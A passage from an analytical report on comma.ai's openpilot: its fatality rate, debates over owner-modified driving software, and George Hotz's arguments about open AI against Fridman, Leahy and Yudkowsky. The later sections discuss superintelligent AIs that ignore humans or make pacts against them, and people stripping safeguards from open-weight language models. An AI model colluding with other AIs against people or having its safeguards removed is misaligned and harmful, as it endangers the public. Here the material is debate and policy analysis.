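comma.ai's defenders could point out that three deaths in 414 million miles is a low number. It comes to 0.72 deaths per 100 million miles, and the national rate for all American driving is roughly one. The comparison does not work, for reasons that mostly make openpilot look safer than the evidence supports.

One problem is that the 414 million miles include those that owners drove themselves. If openpilot's share was still 56%, as in 2025, it drove about 232 million miles, and the rate rises to 1.3. That figure is also unreliable because it assumes openpilot was driving in both fatal crashes, which NHTSA has not established.

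The roads and cars differ too. Owners probably use openpilot most on motorways, where fewer people die per mile than on other roads, and openpilot works only in fairly recent cars. The national figure also includes old cars, motorcycles and driving on country lanes at night.

Three deaths are also too few to give a stable rate. If the deaths were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.15 to 2.1 deaths per 100 million miles. The real uncertainty is wider because two of the three people appear to have died in the same car.

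Finally, some crashes may be missing. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires certain companies to report crashes involving Level 2 systems, but a company can report only the crashes it knows about. According to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Ford learned of the fatal BlueCruise crash in San Antonio two weeks later, from a social media post, and of the one in Philadelphia after a month, when federal investigators contacted it. comma.ai may be more likely to miss crashes, because it is far smaller than Ford and doesn't build the cars, its customers can turn off uploads, and drivers of banned forks cannot send any. A single unreported crash with one death would raise openpilot's rate by a third.

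## How openpilot is used in arguments about open-source AI

Few people have used openpilot to argue about open-source AI in general. Most commentators who object to openpilot being open source ask the narrower question of whether owners should be free to change the software that drives their cars. Hotz has argued at length that everyone should have powerful AI, but he does not appear to have offered openpilot as evidence.

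### Commentary from 2016 to 2026

Six days after comma.ai published its code, Constellation Research's *Is An Open-Source Self-Driving Car System Really a Good Idea?* (2016) questioned Hotz's comparison of openpilot with Android, arguing that a phone's operating system does not have the same safety implications. The article also warned that open-source code is not necessarily good code, and said comma.ai would need solid governance and quality control by the time it released version 1.0. Openpilot has not yet reached version 1.0, and its October 2026 release was 0.11.2.

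Steve Wilson, an analyst at Constellation Research, wanted regulators to step in. He told the firm that "you cannot be allowed to modify your own self-driving car" when doing so might endanger the public. He expected regulators to win and hoped they would do so before anyone died. NHTSA opened its investigation almost ten years later, after three deaths.

Wilson also thought that faulty software could kill far more people than exploding petrol tanks like those of the 1970s Ford Pinto. This is possible because every car that runs the software has the same fault. By that reasoning, a carmaker's update to a million cars is a bigger danger than a fork with a few hundred users, so this is a weak reason to single out modified versions.

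Others saw the release mainly as a business story. Fortune (2016) wrote that comma.ai had probably advanced its larger plan by giving up the fight to sell its kit.

The argument about modification resumed in September 2026, when a man calling himself Mike LaBarbera posted a video of his Tesla Model Y driving with a comma four. He said the car was running sunnypilot. Landymore reported that LaBarbera's subscription to Full Self-Driving, Tesla's own driver-assistance system, had ended in January, and that he was pleased to be "no longer renting a closed system". Cairo Smith objected to "letting people run any software they want" on a self-driving car, in a reply that drew more likes than the video.

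Smith objects to what owners may install, not to what companies may publish. A law that followed his view would also stop owners from installing closed systems not made by the carmaker, but it would still let comma.ai publish all its code for researchers to read and test.

Some of the harshest critics were supporters of mainstream self-driving cars. One was furious at the thought of a fatal accident caused by somebody choosing "an opensource repo with 3,000 stars" over Tesla's system, which the critic considered much better. GitHub stars show how many people have bookmarked a project, not how well it has been tested. Hotz said in 2023 that Tesla had always been one to two years ahead. That is a good reason for a Tesla owner to pay for Tesla's system, but the system isn't available to the owner of an old Corolla.

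Another critic imagined being hit on the way home with the family because of "some vibe coded PR", meaning a change to the software that someone had asked an AI model to write. Landymore similarly worried about inexperienced people using AI to customise openpilot. People can now rewrite openpilot's controls without understanding any of them, though a model's code need not be worse than a hobbyist's.

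### Hotz's case for giving everyone AI

Hotz made his general case in a 2023 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for George Hotz*). He was worried about what people would do with AI, especially if only a small group had powerful AI, rather than about machines turning on people of their own accord.

He argued that the people who gain power are usually the wrong ones, so restricting AI to trusted authorities will probably put it in bad hands. If everybody has AI, he said, more good people than bad people will have it, because "good outnumbers bad", and they can use it to defend themselves. He imagined an AI on his own computer that would spot propaganda from a thousand fake accounts and filter it out, as an ad blocker removes advertising.

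Hotz thought wide distribution would also stop any one AI from taking over. "There's no way you end up paper clipped if everybody has an AI," he said, referring to a thought experiment in which an AI whose goal is to make paperclips turns the whole world into them. He said he could respect someone who thought nobody should have such technology, but not someone who wanted to reserve it for a chosen few.

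Yet he told the Lex Fridman Podcast that companies need not publish their model weights. He thought it would be "polite" to publish the designs of models and any fundamental breakthroughs, but accepted that a company might keep the weights secret because they were its product. He objected to secrecy in the name of safety. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument, because very few people can afford to train a leading model from a published design, so somebody has to release the weights if everybody is to have one. comma.ai does nearly the reverse of what he recommends, publishing its driving model's weights but keeping its current training code private.

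### What his opponents replied

Fridman thought language models would make violence easier for people with money but no technical knowledge. Hotz answered that anyone who couldn't find out how to build a bomb also couldn't get the materials, which are partly controlled. Fridman then said that one person with a thousand convincing bots might manipulate millions of people. Hotz replied that intelligence agencies were already doing this, and that a lone hacker can't keep up a campaign for years as they can. But persistence is one of the easier things to automate, so Hotz's answer depends on AI remaining a poor substitute for an agency's staff.

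Connor Leahy, founder of the AI safety company Conjecture, debated Hotz the same year. Leahy shared the fear of a small group seizing control, but doubted that things would get that far. He argued that unless researchers first learn to make AI do what people want, handing out superintelligent systems will produce many AIs that compete or cooperate with one another and ignore humans, rather than a loyal defender for each person. Hotz replied that many inconsistent AIs would pull society in every direction, so they would never agree to get rid of people. Leahy answered that they would not have to agree, because each could pursue some other goal that left no room for humans.

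Leahy also asked what happens if attack is easier than defence. Hotz had said he would post a much better AI algorithm on GitHub as soon as he discovered one, because otherwise the government would take it. Leahy pointed out that people who openly want humanity to die would then have it too. Hotz conceded this, but compared releasing the algorithm to Signal, the encrypted messaging app, which he considers a great good even though terrorists use it. The comparison works only if the worst users can do limited damage. When Leahy proposed a weapon that anyone could build in a kitchen and nobody could stop, Hotz said that in such a world "we're dead no matter what". Leahy thought people might be able to agree not to build it. Hotz believed this would take a tyranny, and said he would rather die.

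This is a serious weakness in the claim that good outnumbers bad, because being in the majority doesn't help much where one attacker can do more harm than a thousand defenders can prevent.

Hotz opposes regulation that would concentrate control of AI, but he accepted one kind of restriction. He told Leahy that he would support a law to prevent any organisation from controlling more than half of the world's computing power, and perhaps one with a limit as low as 20%.

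Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone, argued against the idea of defence in a debate with Hotz in August 2023. He compared humans to planets, helpful AIs to moons and the most powerful AIs to suns, and said that no number of planets and moons outweighs a sun. Hotz asked why the powerful AIs would side with each other against humans, when humans fight each other all the time. Yudkowsky replied that sufficiently intelligent systems would find a way to make binding agreements, because fighting wastes resources. Hotz thought such agreements were impossible and expected the AIs to fight forever.

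Hotz called this the crux of their disagreement, but he probably would not win the larger argument even if he were right about it. Endless war between superintelligent machines could easily kill the people living among them. Hotz had argued earlier that a superintelligent AI would go after easier resources first, such as Jupiter. When the moderator, Dwarkesh Patel, asked why it would not kill him later, Hotz said this would happen slowly and be a problem for future generations.

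Miessler (2023), in *Thoughts on the Eliezer vs. Hotz AI Safety Debate*, thought Hotz lost, partly because his argument was hard to identify. Miessler understood it to be mainly that AI would improve slowly enough for people to prepare, and disagreed because GPT-4 had followed GPT-2 so quickly. He saw some hope, however, because early disasters would probably be highly visible and frighten governments into acting.

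### Where openpilot comes into it

openpilot hardly features in any of this. In the Fridman interview Hotz discussed it as an engineering project. With Yudkowsky he brought up self-driving cars to show that he could forecast, saying that he had predicted in 2015 that they would not arrive within ten years.

He came closest to using openpilot as evidence with Leahy, when he argued against a pause in AI development. People complain if a comma device causes one accident, he said, but what if there would have been five without it? This argument compares a new risk with the existing one, and it would apply equally to Tesla's closed system. It was also hypothetical, and openpilot's crash record is too limited to show that it prevents any accidents, let alone five for each one it causes.

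Part of Hotz's case is that people could defend themselves with their own AI, which would have to be nearly as good as the attacker's. The history of openpilot suggests that an open project can stay a fairly steady distance behind a much richer closed one, since Hotz thought Tesla would probably always keep its lead of one or two years. A two-year gap matters little if driver assistance improves gradually, but it could be decisive if Yudkowsky is right about how fast AI could advance.

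### Comparing openpilot with open-weight language models

None of these commentators compares openpilot in detail with open-weight language models, such as Meta's Llama, whose weights anyone can download. The comparison below is therefore this report's own analysis.

openpilot's safety code can act as a fixed check because commands to steer, accelerate and brake are numbers that it can compare with a limit. A language model produces text, and no number separates a harmless paragraph about chemistry from a dangerous one. Companies that run language models on their own servers can screen requests and answers, often with a second model. Once they publish the weights, whoever downloads them decides whether to screen anything.

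The people who could remove the check also have different motives. A driver who weakens openpilot's safety code will be in the car when it fails, whereas someone who wants to write malware with a language model strips its safeguards because they block that use, and puts other people at risk.

A fixed check can still work for a language model when the harm must pass through something that another person controls. For example, if a model can spend money, a bank can cap the payments, and changing the model's weights will not raise the cap. Hotz's reply to Fridman about bombs relied on such a check, since it assumed that somebody controls the materials. Controlling materials would not stop propaganda, which needs none, or malware, which needs only a computer.

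openpilot also depends heavily on one company. Most users buy comma.ai's device, so NHTSA knows whom to question and could order that company to carry out a recall. comma.ai's bans on forks are weak for a reason that Hotz would approve of: he told the Lex Fridman Podcast that his basic objection to cloud computing is "who owns the off switch", and openpilot runs on a device that belongs to the driver.

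The developer of an open-weight language model has even less control, because the model runs on general-purpose computers from many sellers. A model's size used to limit a little who could run it. In 2023 Hotz was planning a $15,000 machine that could run the largest Llama model, with 65 billion parameters, on power from an ordinary wall socket. Most households couldn't afford that but a criminal gang could, and anyone could rent similar computers by the hour.

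The largest difference is probably how much harm one misuse can do. A person with a dangerous fork can crash one car at a time, which can be terrible for the people involved but leaves time to find and correct the fault, while a person with a language model can run thousands of copies at once. Hotz and Leahy disagreed about how bad the worst outcome could be, and openpilot cannot settle that question because nothing anyone does with it could come near the disasters Leahy had in mind.

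Hotz's claim about defence also can't be tested with openpilot, because installing a good fork gives a driver almost no protection from a neighbour's bad one. The Toyota in Louisiana hit a parked police car, and no software in the police car could have moved it out of the way.

Neither openpilot nor an open-weight language model can really be withdrawn after release, since people keep their copies. But comma.ai can publish a corrected version, and most drivers will want it because it makes their own cars safer. Someone misusing a language model has no reason to replace it with a safer one. A regulator can also stop the sale of comma devices, and existing ones wear out, whereas a file of weights lasts as long as anyone keeps a copy. Miessler may be right that a visible disaster would bring new laws within days. Those laws could punish people for using a model they had already downloaded, but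 police would first have to find those users.
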